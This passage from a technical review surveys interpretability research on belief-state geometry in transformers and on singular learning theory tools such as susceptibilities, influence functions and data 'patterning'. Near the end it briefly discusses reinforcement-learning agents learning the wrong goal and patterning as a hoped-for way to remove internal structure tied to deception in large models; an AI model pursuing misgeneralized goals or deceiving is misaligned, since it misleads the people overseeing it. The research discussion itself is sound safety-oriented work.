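These figures are averages over all the coins, and individual coins can differ. Suppose a predictor is given the contents of the bag of 29 coins and then shown flips of the fair coin. Before the first flip, it correctly gives heads a probability of one half, and its loss is 0.693. If the first flip is heads, it gives more weight to coins that favour heads and raises the probability of another head to 0.656. Its expected loss on the next flip rises to 0.744, then falls again with later flips. The transformers' loss followed the predicted curve, including the early rise. Simplex reports that the rise is larger and the recovery slower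 when the training data contain more coins. A model's performance on one task in context therefore depends on the other tasks in its training data.

Riechers and colleagues also built a small model of the situation in which induction heads are useful. One source produces text about Mr. Dursley and the other about Mr. Wonka, with filler words in between. The first name in a text identifies the source, and the same name should follow every later "Mr." The transformers' loss changed suddenly as they learned this, a pattern that Anthropic's researchers had linked to the formation of induction heads. A recurrent network showed a similar change, even though it has no attention heads. Simplex takes this as preliminary evidence that induction heads are one example of a broader class of mechanisms for identifying a source.

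The word "implies" in the paper's title is justified only in a narrow sense. For a process whose statistics do not change over time, average uncertainty about the next token can't increase as the context grows. Any model that reaches the lowest possible loss must show the same pattern, whatever happens inside it. Computational mechanics adds a way to calculate the exact curve, and the experiments confirm that small transformers come close to it. The experiments explain little about why a model can handle a kind of task absent from its training data, which is the more puzzling part of in-context learning. Riechers and colleagues left that for later work.

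A power law in a real language model would not confirm the explanation either, because nested grammar, such as brackets within brackets, can produce one from a single source. Simplex says it does not yet know how the two causes interact.

### "Quantum" descriptions on ordinary computers

In Simplex's next paper, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) use "quantum" to refer to a mathematical way of recording what an observer knows, which can be far more compact than a list of probabilities over hidden states. They trained ordinary networks on ordinary computers and do not claim that any quantum physics took place.

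The hidden states of an HMM are mutually exclusive, and each corner of the belief triangle represents certainty about one of them. A qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, has a continuous range of states of certainty that partly overlap. These form the surface of a ball, with the uncertain states inside, and three coordinates locate any state on or in the ball. One qubit can generate some random processes that an HMM would need infinitely many states to produce. "Post-quantum" refers to hypothetical theories physicists have studied that allow even more freedom than quantum mechanics.

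The update formula stays the same in all three cases, but the matrices may now contain negative entries, provided that no sequence of symbols has a negative probability. A belief still determines the probability of every possible future, but its coordinates need not be probabilities.

Riechers and colleagues compared three processes. They concatenated the activations from all of a network's layers, fitted a linear map from these to the beliefs, and used R² to measure how well the map preserved the angles between pairs of beliefs. As an alternative description, they used HMMs that approximate each process by remembering only the last three symbols.

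| Process | Smallest exact HMM | Most compact exact description | Match with compact description | Match with three-symbol approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 states | The HMM itself | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | Infinitely many states | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Infinitely many states | A three-dimensional post-quantum model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The figures cover transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Two other recurrent designs learned the same shapes, while untrained networks gave a poor fit. The geometry hardly depends on the architecture, which supports Simplex's view that the shapes come from the data.

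The contrast between the last two columns is less informative than it looks. A network that uses more than three symbols of context won't match a description based on only the last three, whether or not anything quantum is involved. The approximation also matches poorly for Mess3, where an ordinary HMM is the correct description. In addition, the belief in the Bloch Walk process corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of the next symbol, as Simplex's researchers acknowledged in a later paper, so finding the belief in the activations is no more surprising than it was for Mess3.

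The paper's main contribution is therefore to the theory. Simplex had expected activations to lie inside a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and it could now allow a much wider range of shapes. This also gave Simplex a reason to question sparse autoencoders, whose design assumes that a network with enough dimensions would give each feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others. In belief geometry, directions would overlap even then, because pasts with similar futures lie close together. An autoencoder built on the wrong assumption might split one meaningful shape into many separate features.

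### Five parts in ten dimensions

Text depends on so many things at once that even compact descriptions become too large. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks save space by keeping separate beliefs about different parts of the world.

As in Mess3, a belief about a three-state process takes two numbers, because the three probabilities must add up to one. Five such processes have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together takes 242 numbers. But if the five processes are independent, the probability of a joint state is the product of five separate probabilities. A network can then store five separate beliefs of two numbers each, or ten in total, without losing any information. With 20 processes, the joint belief would take about 3.5 billion numbers and the separate beliefs would take 40.

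The same saving is possible when the parts influence one another, as long as the visible tokens account for all of that influence. Shai and colleagues call such parts conditionally independent. If the tokens don't account for all the correlation between the parts, the separate beliefs are only an approximation.

In the experiments, three of the parts were Mess3 processes and two were Bloch Walks. Beliefs about a Bloch Walk also take two numbers to describe, even though it is not a three-state HMM, so the count is the same. At each step, every part emitted a hidden sub-symbol, and the researchers replaced the five sub-symbols with a single token, using a different token for each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The network received only these tokens and had to learn from their sequences that the process had separate parts.

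The main network had a residual stream of 120 dimensions. Before training, it took about 100 of them to account for 95 percent of the variation in its activations, and by the end it took 11. By this measure, separate beliefs would take 10 dimensions and a joint belief would take 135. The joint belief couldn't fit in this network, so this result alone can't show that a network with enough room would still keep the beliefs separate. A network with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which is better evidence because it had ample room for the joint belief.

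Shai and colleagues then tested whether each part had its own directions in the residual stream. They varied one part's sub-symbols while holding the other four parts fixed, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions for the five parts added up to 14, but the parts together spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The division was already present in the embeddings, before any attention. The embeddings used about 12 directions, the number needed to record the five sub-symbols.

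The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones to test whether networks separate the parts even when doing so makes their predictions less accurate. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and each noise token is misleading about all five parts. The correct beliefs about the parts therefore become correlated, and ten numbers are no longer enough to represent them. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level tested. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually spread into further dimensions and the transformers' predictions improved.

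Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward representing parts separately. A simpler explanation may be that training finds the largest improvements first, since tracking each part reduces the loss a great deal and tracking the correlations between parts reduces it only slightly more. The noise experiment does not clearly distinguish between these explanations. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently, and the pattern blurred in larger ones.

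This is nevertheless Simplex's most important result after 2024, because it offers an answer to the objection that real models have too few dimensions for their beliefs. It also specifies what to look for in a large model: many small subspaces at nearly right angles to each other, each holding the belief about one part. It is unknown whether language divides into such parts, and the researchers noted that finding the subspaces would require new tools that don't depend on having the answer in advance.

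### A reasoning experiment outside the theory

Simplex's founders had already co-written one paper on a large language model, but it did not use belief states. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) examines what changes when a model learns to reason at length before answering. Ward did the work at MATS under the supervision of Riechers and Shai.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) retrains a model with little compute by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small correction to each weight matrix. In a rank-1 LoRA, each correction consists of two vectors. The dot product of the first vector with the incoming activations gives a single number, which multiplies the second vector to produce the correction's output. Researchers can therefore follow everything the corrections do by recording one number per matrix for each token.

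Ward and colleagues trained such an adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The adapter had less than 0.03 percent as many trainable parameters as the model. They compared the adapted model with one retrained in full on the same data.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full retraining | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
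| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter produced 448 numbers per token. A language model judged what each number responded to and rated 22 percent as having one clear meaning. It gave the same rating to 62 percent of the features from a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers. Many of these features responded to mathematical symbols or to words that mark a step in an argument.

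The team also tried to steer the model by adding these directions to its activations, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to interrupt its output with "Wait". The paper therefore establishes that a very small change can bring out most of the improvement in reasoning, but not what the individual directions do. The founders showed they could work with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the study is not evidence about their theory, since any interpretability group could have run it.

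### A search in Gemma

In its progress report, Simplex said it was pushing towards applications to large language models. The most direct published attempt to find belief geometry in one is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026), in which an independent researcher searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Simplex gave him a scholarship and computing resources, and he thanks both founders for their support, so the study is not a fully independent check.

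The true beliefs for ordinary text are unknown, so Levinson could not fit a probe to them as Simplex does. He looked for the shape instead, in four steps:

1. He took 16,384 features from a published sparse autoencoder for layer 20 and grouped those that write to similar directions in the residual stream.
2. For each group, he trained a small network to describe the group's activity as a mixture of a few extreme points, the corners of a possible belief shape.
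3. He kept the groups for which three or more corners gave a clearly good description. There were 13, of which 11 had three corners and two had four.
4. He tested whether the position within the shape helps to predict the model's output, and whether moving the activations towards a corner changes the text.

He first tried the method on a small transformer trained on five parallel processes like those in the factored-representations paper. The method found a group of features for each process without labels, although the groups' match with the true beliefs ranged from an R² of 0.31 to 0.89.

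Levinson's main worry was that a triangle in Gemma might not represent a belief. Three features that each respond to a different kind of text could produce a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. He reasoned that if the model does represent mixtures, the full set of coordinates should predict next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. He made this comparison on 50 tokens for each group.

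Three groups passed for text near the corners and four for text in the interior, where mixtures matter most. Two passed both tests, so five of the 13 passed at least one. For comparison, he had divided the features at random and kept the three random groups that looked most like the real candidates. None of these passed. (One caption in the paper has a random group passing the interior test, but the figures beneath it show that it did not.)

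Levinson calls it the study's central finding that five real groups passed and no random ones did, but this is weak evidence. If the five passes fell at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would fail about 29 percent of the time. His very small p-values don't change this, because they come from comparing tokens within a group. The random groups were also mostly larger, with 17 to 51 features compared with 4 to 26 in the real ones. The test uses whichever single feature predicts a token best, so a larger group has more chances to beat its own coordinates. The coordinates also contain at least two independent numbers, while a single feature contains only one, so beating the best feature may show only that the group carries several kinds of useful information.

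The steering tests were inconclusive. Language models wrote a description of each corner, and another model judged whether steered text matched the target corner's description. The eight real groups with corners clear enough to test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36.

The group with the highest score had corners that seem to stand for first, second and third person, and it was the only group with both a positive steering score and a predictive advantage. But the judge could hardly recognize text from the second-person corner, and the advantage disappeared in the interior, where a true belief about grammatical person should matter most. Another group had a consistent advantage everywhere, but its corners were too unclear for steering. Levinson suggests it may combine several distinctions unrelated to a single belief. He presents the study as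 preliminary and says confirming the interpretation would require texts in which the hidden variable is known.

### Known processes, prompts and steering

Other researchers approached the same problem by keeping some control over the hidden variable. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompts Qwen 3.5 9B, a pretrained model, with long sequences from Mess3 and other HMMs. Researchers know the correct beliefs for these sequences, but the model has to work out the process as it reads. Linear probes recovered the belief geometry from its activations. The fit was visibly weaker over the first 250 tokens, with an average R² of 0.94 for some processes but only 0.57 for another. The model's predictions were also still poor at that stage.

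This experiment extends Simplex's findings to a large general-purpose model, and the geometry becomes clearer as the model learns the process. The sequences are still artificial, though, and with Mess3, beliefs still cannot be separated from next-symbol predictions. The experiment shows that a language model can track a simple hidden process when a prompt contains nothing else, but not that it does the same for a speaker's mood or the topic of an essay.

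*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes this objection to the earlier experiments and proposes a test that avoids it. Its method generates text that reads naturally but depends on a hidden variable, which changes according to rules the researcher chooses, so the correct belief can be calculated. This is close to what Levinson said was missing. The paper also distinguishes the arrangement of a variable's possible values in the activations, such as the days of the week in a circle, from the arrangement of the model's beliefs about which value is correct. The two are easy to confuse, but finding the first does not establish the second.

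*Stories in Space* (2026) studies real concepts by measuring a model's beliefs about a story's emotions or genre as the story unfolds. These beliefs follow fairly smooth paths through a low-dimensional space, and probes can predict them from the model's activations. The geometry also helps predict the side effects of steering. When researchers steer the model towards sadness, its belief in anger often rises too, because the two emotions lie near each other in the space. The researchers measured these beliefs from the model's behaviour and had no optimal predictor to compare them to. The study supports the broad idea that beliefs have a geometry, but it does not test the exact shapes that computational mechanics would predict.

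A curved shape also affects how researchers should intervene. Steering usually adds a fixed direction to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares this with steering along the curve that the activations trace as the mean of a distribution goes from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line took the model's predictions far from any distribution of the intended kind, while following the curve kept them much closer to the target. Ward and Levinson both steered by adding fixed directions, which may have contributed to their weak results, although neither study tested this.

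*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) returned to Mess3 to study how the representation changes with scale, using the same settings and ten-symbol sequences as in 2024.

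## 2025 to 2026: Timaeus moves from measuring structure to reading and shaping it

By the end of 2024, Timaeus could estimate the LLC of a whole network or of a single attention head, but it could not tell from the LLC what the network had learned or from which data. Starting in 2025, it built tools that match parts of a network with the data they respond to. It then tried to use the same mathematics in reverse, to choose training data that would produce a structure it wanted.

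The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason for this change. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about generally intelligent systems in wide use. It calls for a statistical theory of how structure in the data produces structure in a model, and how the model's structure determines generalization.

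Testing the two networks on the right unfamiliar inputs would distinguish them without any such theory, so the argument is strongest when nobody knows which inputs to try.

### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed their main tool from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetization changes in a weak magnetic field. They replaced the material with a neural network and the field with a small change in the data.

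Suppose a fraction *h* of the data comes from a new source, such as legal text. This changes the local posterior around the trained parameters, and with it the average of any property φ of the network. The susceptibility is the rate of that change when *h* is zero, divided by *n*β:

χ = (1/*n*β) · d⟨φ⟩/d*h*,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the local posterior.

Researchers can calculate this without retraining the network. Adding the new source changes the loss by *h*ΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the original data. Settings that do badly on the new source therefore lose weight in the posterior. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Taking the derivative gives

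χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

the negative covariance of the two quantities over parameters sampled near the trained model. The SGLD sampler from the earlier experiments supplies the samples.

For an attention head, φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights move. The new source can be as small as one token in one context, and ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the overall loss. The table gives an invented example with four samples, for a model whose loss is 3.0 at its trained parameters.

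| Sample | Overall loss | Rise, φ | Loss on token 1 | Loss on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

For token 1, ΔL is −2.1, −2.0, −1.7 and −1.6, with a mean of −1.85. The mean of φ is 0.25. Multiplying the two differences from their means in each row gives 0.0375, 0.0075, 0.0075 and 0.0375, which average 0.0225. The head's susceptibility to token 1 is the negative of this average, −0.0225. The same calculation for token 2 gives +0.03.

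Changes to the head that harm the model also make token 1 less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". The same changes make token 2 more likely, which suggests that the head normally lowers its probability. They call this "suppression". The estimator they use differs slightly from a plain covariance because it takes the average of ΔL from separate samples in which the whole network changes. They also rescale each head's values before comparing them.

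A head's susceptibility is roughly proportional to how fast its LLC changes as the data shift. It therefore shares the LLC's weakness of depending on the sampler. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

### Reading a small language model

The team measured all 16 attention heads of the two-layer, 3-million-parameter language model that Timaeus had used since 2024. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, emails and patents. For each layer, they made a table with one row per token and one column per head. They then used PCA to find the main ways the heads' responses varied together.

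The largest component accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. All the heads responded alike, with positive values for word endings and negative ones for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. The next component accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, respectively, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four copies of the model, which were trained from different random seeds. A third component included three heads known to match brackets, but also others whose role was less clear.

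PCA found the induction circuit without being given any information about it, which is a real success. But the team already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, and simpler methods can find the main ones. For example, a standard score based on where a head attends identifies induction heads directly, although its users must already know what an induction head does.

Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with ablation. For the two heads and two datasets they plotted, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much its loss changed when they removed the head. Susceptibilities therefore contain different information, though that doesn't by itself make them more useful. Some of this information clearly concerns context, since one head's susceptibility to the token "to" was positive in ordinary English sentences from scientific papers and negative where it was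 part of a typesetting command.

The measurements are expensive because each part of the network needs its own sampling run. The token-level results for the four small models took about 800 hours on high-end graphics processors. Baker and colleagues also ran the method on every attention head of two larger models from Pythia, a family of open models made for research. One checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion. The researchers did not expect PCA alone to find interesting structure in models of that size.

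Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used the same small model to look for structure that nobody had described. They mapped the tokens at four points in training with UMAP, a program that tries to keep points together if they are close in the original data, which had 16 dimensions. The map was a long, thin body that grew thicker between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads form. Over the same period, the direction linked to the induction circuit went from accounting for 2.3 percent of the variation among tokens that repeat an earlier pair to 6.4 percent.

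Wang and colleagues found a group of spaces and line breaks that split from the body and later rejoined it as a "spacing fin". The further out a token lies on the fin, the more spacing tokens tend to come before it. They suggest that the model has learned to count these tokens, but could not explain how. The order might also arise without counting, for example if the model becomes more certain as a run of spaces gets longer.

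The overall shape was very similar in all four copies of the model. UMAP can distort distances, but the averages of the original susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces. The fin is probably prominent partly because the model's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens. It is still the best example of what Timaeus wanted from the method, because researchers found it without deciding in advance what to look for.

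### Spectroscopy

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M and replaced visual inspection with an algorithm. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. A random group has a conductance near 1, and a group with no outside links has a conductance of 0.

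The search found 510 clusters. Some separate uses of the same token by function. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis belong to different clusters. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, they judged that one theme described more than 90 percent of the examples.

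The name comes from the study of materials through the light they absorb or emit, which is strongest at certain natural frequencies. The equivalent of those frequencies in text, according to Gordon and colleagues, is a set of modes. Imagine an enormous table with a row for every context, a column for every next token, and the true probabilities as entries. A standard matrix decomposition breaks this table into modes, each pairing a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations. The susceptibility of token *y* after context *x* is then

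χ(*x*, *y*) = Σ [how far each pair of patterns explains *y* after *x*] × [the model's response to that pair] − a constant.

The first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities, which explains how clusters could form. But nobody can build the full table for real text, so researchers cannot use the theory to predict which clusters will appear. The claim that each cluster reflects a mode is still a hypothesis.

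Sparse autoencoders find much of the same structure. For 259 of the 510 clusters, Gordon and colleagues found a matching feature in published autoencoders for Pythia-70M, one that was unusually active on that cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on other clusters' tokens. They caution against reading much into the match rate, because autoencoders can assign several features to a token, while their method assigns it to at most one cluster. The clusters also came from a different model. Some of the unmatched clusters could reflect structure that autoencoders miss, but the comparison can't distinguish these from clusters that matter little to the model.

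Older methods had also found meaningful groups of tokens by clustering a network's activations or gradients. No one has yet shown that spectroscopy reveals more than these methods do. Unlike them, susceptibilities have a direct mathematical link to changes in the data.

The method also found fewer clusters in larger models, with new searches finding only 241 to 358. The clusters from Pythia-14M still held together when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that the patterns are not unique to the small model. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the smaller number of clusters probably reflects the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as the number of dimensions grows, and that overlapping responses may blur the clusters.

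### Which examples affect which predictions

Susceptibilities connect data to parts of a network. Developers may also want to know which training examples were responsible for a prediction. The classical tool is the influence function, which estimates how the loss on that prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the prediction, and H is the Hessian of the overall loss, the influence is −*g*₂ · H⁻¹ · *g*₁.

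The formula requires the inverse of H, but a Hessian with flat directions, such as a neural network's, has no inverse. For a large network, H is also too big to compute directly. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by using the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which they adapted to work around one trained set of parameters. Baker and colleagues had pointed out that Bayesian influence is a special case of susceptibility in which φ is the loss on another example:

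BIF = −Cov(loss on example 1, loss on example 2).

The earlier table also illustrates this if we suppose that its rows come from samples in which all the network's weights vary. The losses on the two tokens average 1.4 and 2.7, and their covariance is −0.05. The BIF is therefore +0.05, so more training on token 1 would be expected to raise the loss on token 2. If the two losses had risen and fallen together, the BIF would have been negative, and training on one token would lower the loss on the other.

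A model with one parameter shows how the old and new versions are related. Suppose the overall loss is (*k*/2)*w*² and the losses on two examples have slopes *g*₁ and *g*₂. The classical influence is −*g*₁*g*₂/*k*. The local posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(*n*β*k* + γ), where γ is the strength of the spring, so the BIF is

−*g*₁*g*₂/(*n*β*k* + γ).

If the spring is weak, the two agree apart from the factor *n*β. If *k* is zero, the classical formula fails but the BIF stays finite. Users of classical influence functions commonly handle flat directions by adding a small constant to the curvature, which has the same effect as the spring. So in this simple case the BIF adds nothing to the older method, though it can add something when the loss is not quadratic, the situation SLT was designed for.

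Kreer and colleagues report that the BIF matches the best classical approximations in accuracy. They claim that it scales better with model size and works on networks with billions of parameters. The classical approximations require a large calculation up front, so the BIF is especially efficient for studying a limited set of examples in detail. Someone with a great many questions about one model would have more reason to do that initial calculation.

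Influence measured only at the end of training also can't show when an example mattered. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) connected influence to the stages of a network's development, using toy models and language models. It also examined how induction forms. Hoogland conceived the project and developed its theory.

### Compression and reinforcement learning

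In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues asked whether the LLC is related to how far a model can be compressed. The two valleys used earlier to explain the learning coefficient show a simple connection. To keep the loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, *w* must be accurate to 0.01 if the loss is *w*², but only to 0.1 if it is *w*⁴. The *w*⁴ valley has the lower coefficient, and an engineer can store its parameter with one fewer decimal digit.

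The minimum description length principle generalizes this. Under it, the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the data and the model itself. A two-part code transmits the model's parameters first, then the data in a shorter form that relies on them. For a regular model, the extra length is roughly the BIC's penalty. Urdshals and colleagues proved that singular models have a two-part code whose extra length, for large datasets, depends on the LLC.

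They also examined practical compression schemes, and they answer the question positively in their title. According to Baker and colleagues, the study estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, far larger than the models in which Timaeus had used susceptibilities to identify structure. But the theorem is about an ideal code, and a practical scheme could perform badly for reasons unrelated to complexity.

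Anyone can find out how far a large language model can be compressed by compressing it and measuring the loss, without using SLT. The connection between compression and the LLC is therefore more useful as a check on LLC estimates. If the estimates agree with the compression measurements across many models, that is evidence that the estimates are meaningful at a size where no exact answer exists.

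In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, which is the reward an agent gives up by not following the best possible policy. They proved that the LLC of the regret governs how a generalized Bayesian posterior concentrates on particular policies. As in ordinary SLT, a simple policy with high regret can be preferable at first, before a more complex policy with low regret replaces it.

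They tested this on agents moving around a small grid. Over training, regret fell in sharp steps while the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The theory predicts that the LLC will rise as regret falls, but better policies are often more complex anyway. A plot of regret alone would show when performance jumped, and the LLC adds that complexity changed at the same time. Gridworld training is also very different from the reinforcement learning that companies use on language models.

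Timaeus later discussed an example that illustrates the possible relevance to safety. An agent receives a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", and a Bayesian learner could prefer the simpler policy even though it sometimes misses the reward. This may help explain why agents learn the wrong goal, but it remains a hypothesis.

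### Patterning

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) asked which training data would produce a desired structure in a network. This reverses the question behind all this interpretability work, which is what structure a trained network contains.

Suppose a list of numbers μ describes a network's internal structure, such as the average loss contribution of each attention head. The list *h* contains the weights on different kinds of training data. The matrix of susceptibilities χ gives the effect of a small change in the data:

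dμ = χ d*h*.

To find the data for a desired change in structure, Wang and Murfet invert this relation:

d*h* = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that works for any matrix. If several changes to the data would have the desired effect, it selects the smallest. If none would, it gives the closest approximation.

A PCA-like analysis also makes the equation easier to interpret by breaking χ into pairs. Each pair links one pattern in the data to one pattern of response in the network, with a strength σ. Changing the structure by one unit requires changing the matching data pattern by 1/σ units. If σ is 0.01, the data must change by 100 units, which may be far too large for an equation that assumes small changes. If a structure has no link to the data, the equation gives no way to change it by changing the data.

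Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. The component that separates the circuit from the other heads also gives each training token a score, which is strongly negative for tokens that repeat an earlier pair. They multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting.

| Weight on repeated-pair tokens | Effect on the induction heads | Component's share of variation (one model each) |
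|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hardly any formation | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one head, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier formation and stronger heads | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier formation and stronger heads, often three | 2.16% |

The changes all went in the predicted direction, but they had side effects. Removing the repeated pairs also changed the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. On the original training text, the unmodified model had the lowest loss, and the one trained without repeated pairs had the highest. The component's share of the variation (last column) is a poor measure of the circuit's strength, since it fell in the model with the strongest intervention.

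Unsurprisingly, a network fails to learn induction if training ignores the tokens that induction helps predict. Repeated pairs also have a simple definition, so a researcher could find them with a short search program. The induction experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can identify the right data, but not that they are needed to do so. Wang and Murfet edited the data directly for two further checks. Replacing runs of spaces with single spaces broke up the spacing fin, and adding long runs of closing curly brackets produced a new fin for them.

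Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. It required 7.7 billion forward passes (single runs of the model on a text), while training took the equivalent of about 15 million. To save time, the team measured only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and reused it for up to 20,000 steps.

Wang and Murfet argue that patterning will take less compute relative to training in larger models, because training compute grows with roughly the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint grows in proportion to size. But this comparison is for a fixed number of measured tokens. Larger models also train on more text, and if every training token needs its own measurement, the compute for patterning grows as fast as the compute for training. Wang and Murfet suggest ways around this, such as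 training another model to predict the susceptibilities or intervening only at critical moments.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second experiment tests another use of patterning and builds on earlier work by Li and colleagues, who trained small transformers to decide whether up to 40 parentheses are correctly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as ")(". A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of parenthesis. The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

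Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had described this situation. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. To encourage one rule, Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would raise the LLC of the other. Their equation simplifies if the two rules' lists of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large. The weight on each example should then be proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities under the two rules.

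They measured 1,024 training examples in 30 existing networks, then compared the three that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. The examples with the largest differences were of two recognizable types:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". The team expected these to raise the LLC of the nesting rule and so favour counting.
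- "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and spend more of their length with closing parentheses ahead, as in "))(())". The team expected these to raise the LLC of the counting rule and so favour nesting.

Wang and Murfet made a new dataset with many extra examples of each type and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. The score in the table is the average accuracy on the omitted sequences, which is 0 if every network counts and 1 if every network checks nesting.

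| Training data | Rule expected to gain | Measured change in the LLC | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Counting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Nesting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, the LLC changed as predicted and all 100 networks learned to count, as intended. The "almost equal" data also moved the networks in the desired direction, but it did so by making the nesting rule simpler rather than making the counting rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the linear equation. The new examples replaced more than a third of the incorrectly nested sequences in one dataset and about two thirds in the other.

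The experiment also addresses the old gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. Wang and Murfet used a prediction about the posterior to choose the data, trained with ordinary SGD, and found shifts in the predicted direction. This is stronger evidence than observing that the LLC rises as the loss falls, because they made the prediction before retraining. However, only one of the two interventions followed the predicted route.

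Simpler methods would work here. The most direct is to add correctly labeled examples of the omitted sequences to the training data, which would remove the ambiguity. A developer could also train many networks and keep one that passes the test, since some learned nesting from the original data. Someone who understood both rules might guess that sequences with nearly equal counts would make counting harder. The result is interesting because Wang and Murfet changed the outcome using only examples on which both rules agree, which could be useful when developers can't label the cases they worry about.

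However, they did need those cases to sort the 30 networks by behaviour, as well as trained examples of both the wanted and the unwanted solution. For a problem such as deception in a large model, developers may have no test that reliably separates the two solutions and no example of the honest one. They could not then use patterning, as tested so far, to work out what to measure.

Wang and Murfet present the uses in alignment as future possibilities. Safety training already works largely through the choice of data, and they hope to choose data that targets internal structure instead of outward behaviour. One goal they mention is a model in which no component responds to patterns of deception. They argue that filtering out bad examples may fail because a single pattern can be spread across many texts. Their approach requires someone to specify the unwanted structure in measurable terms, and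 the link between these measurements and safe behaviour is still untested. They changed the data only once, before training began, and leave continuous adjustment during training for later work.

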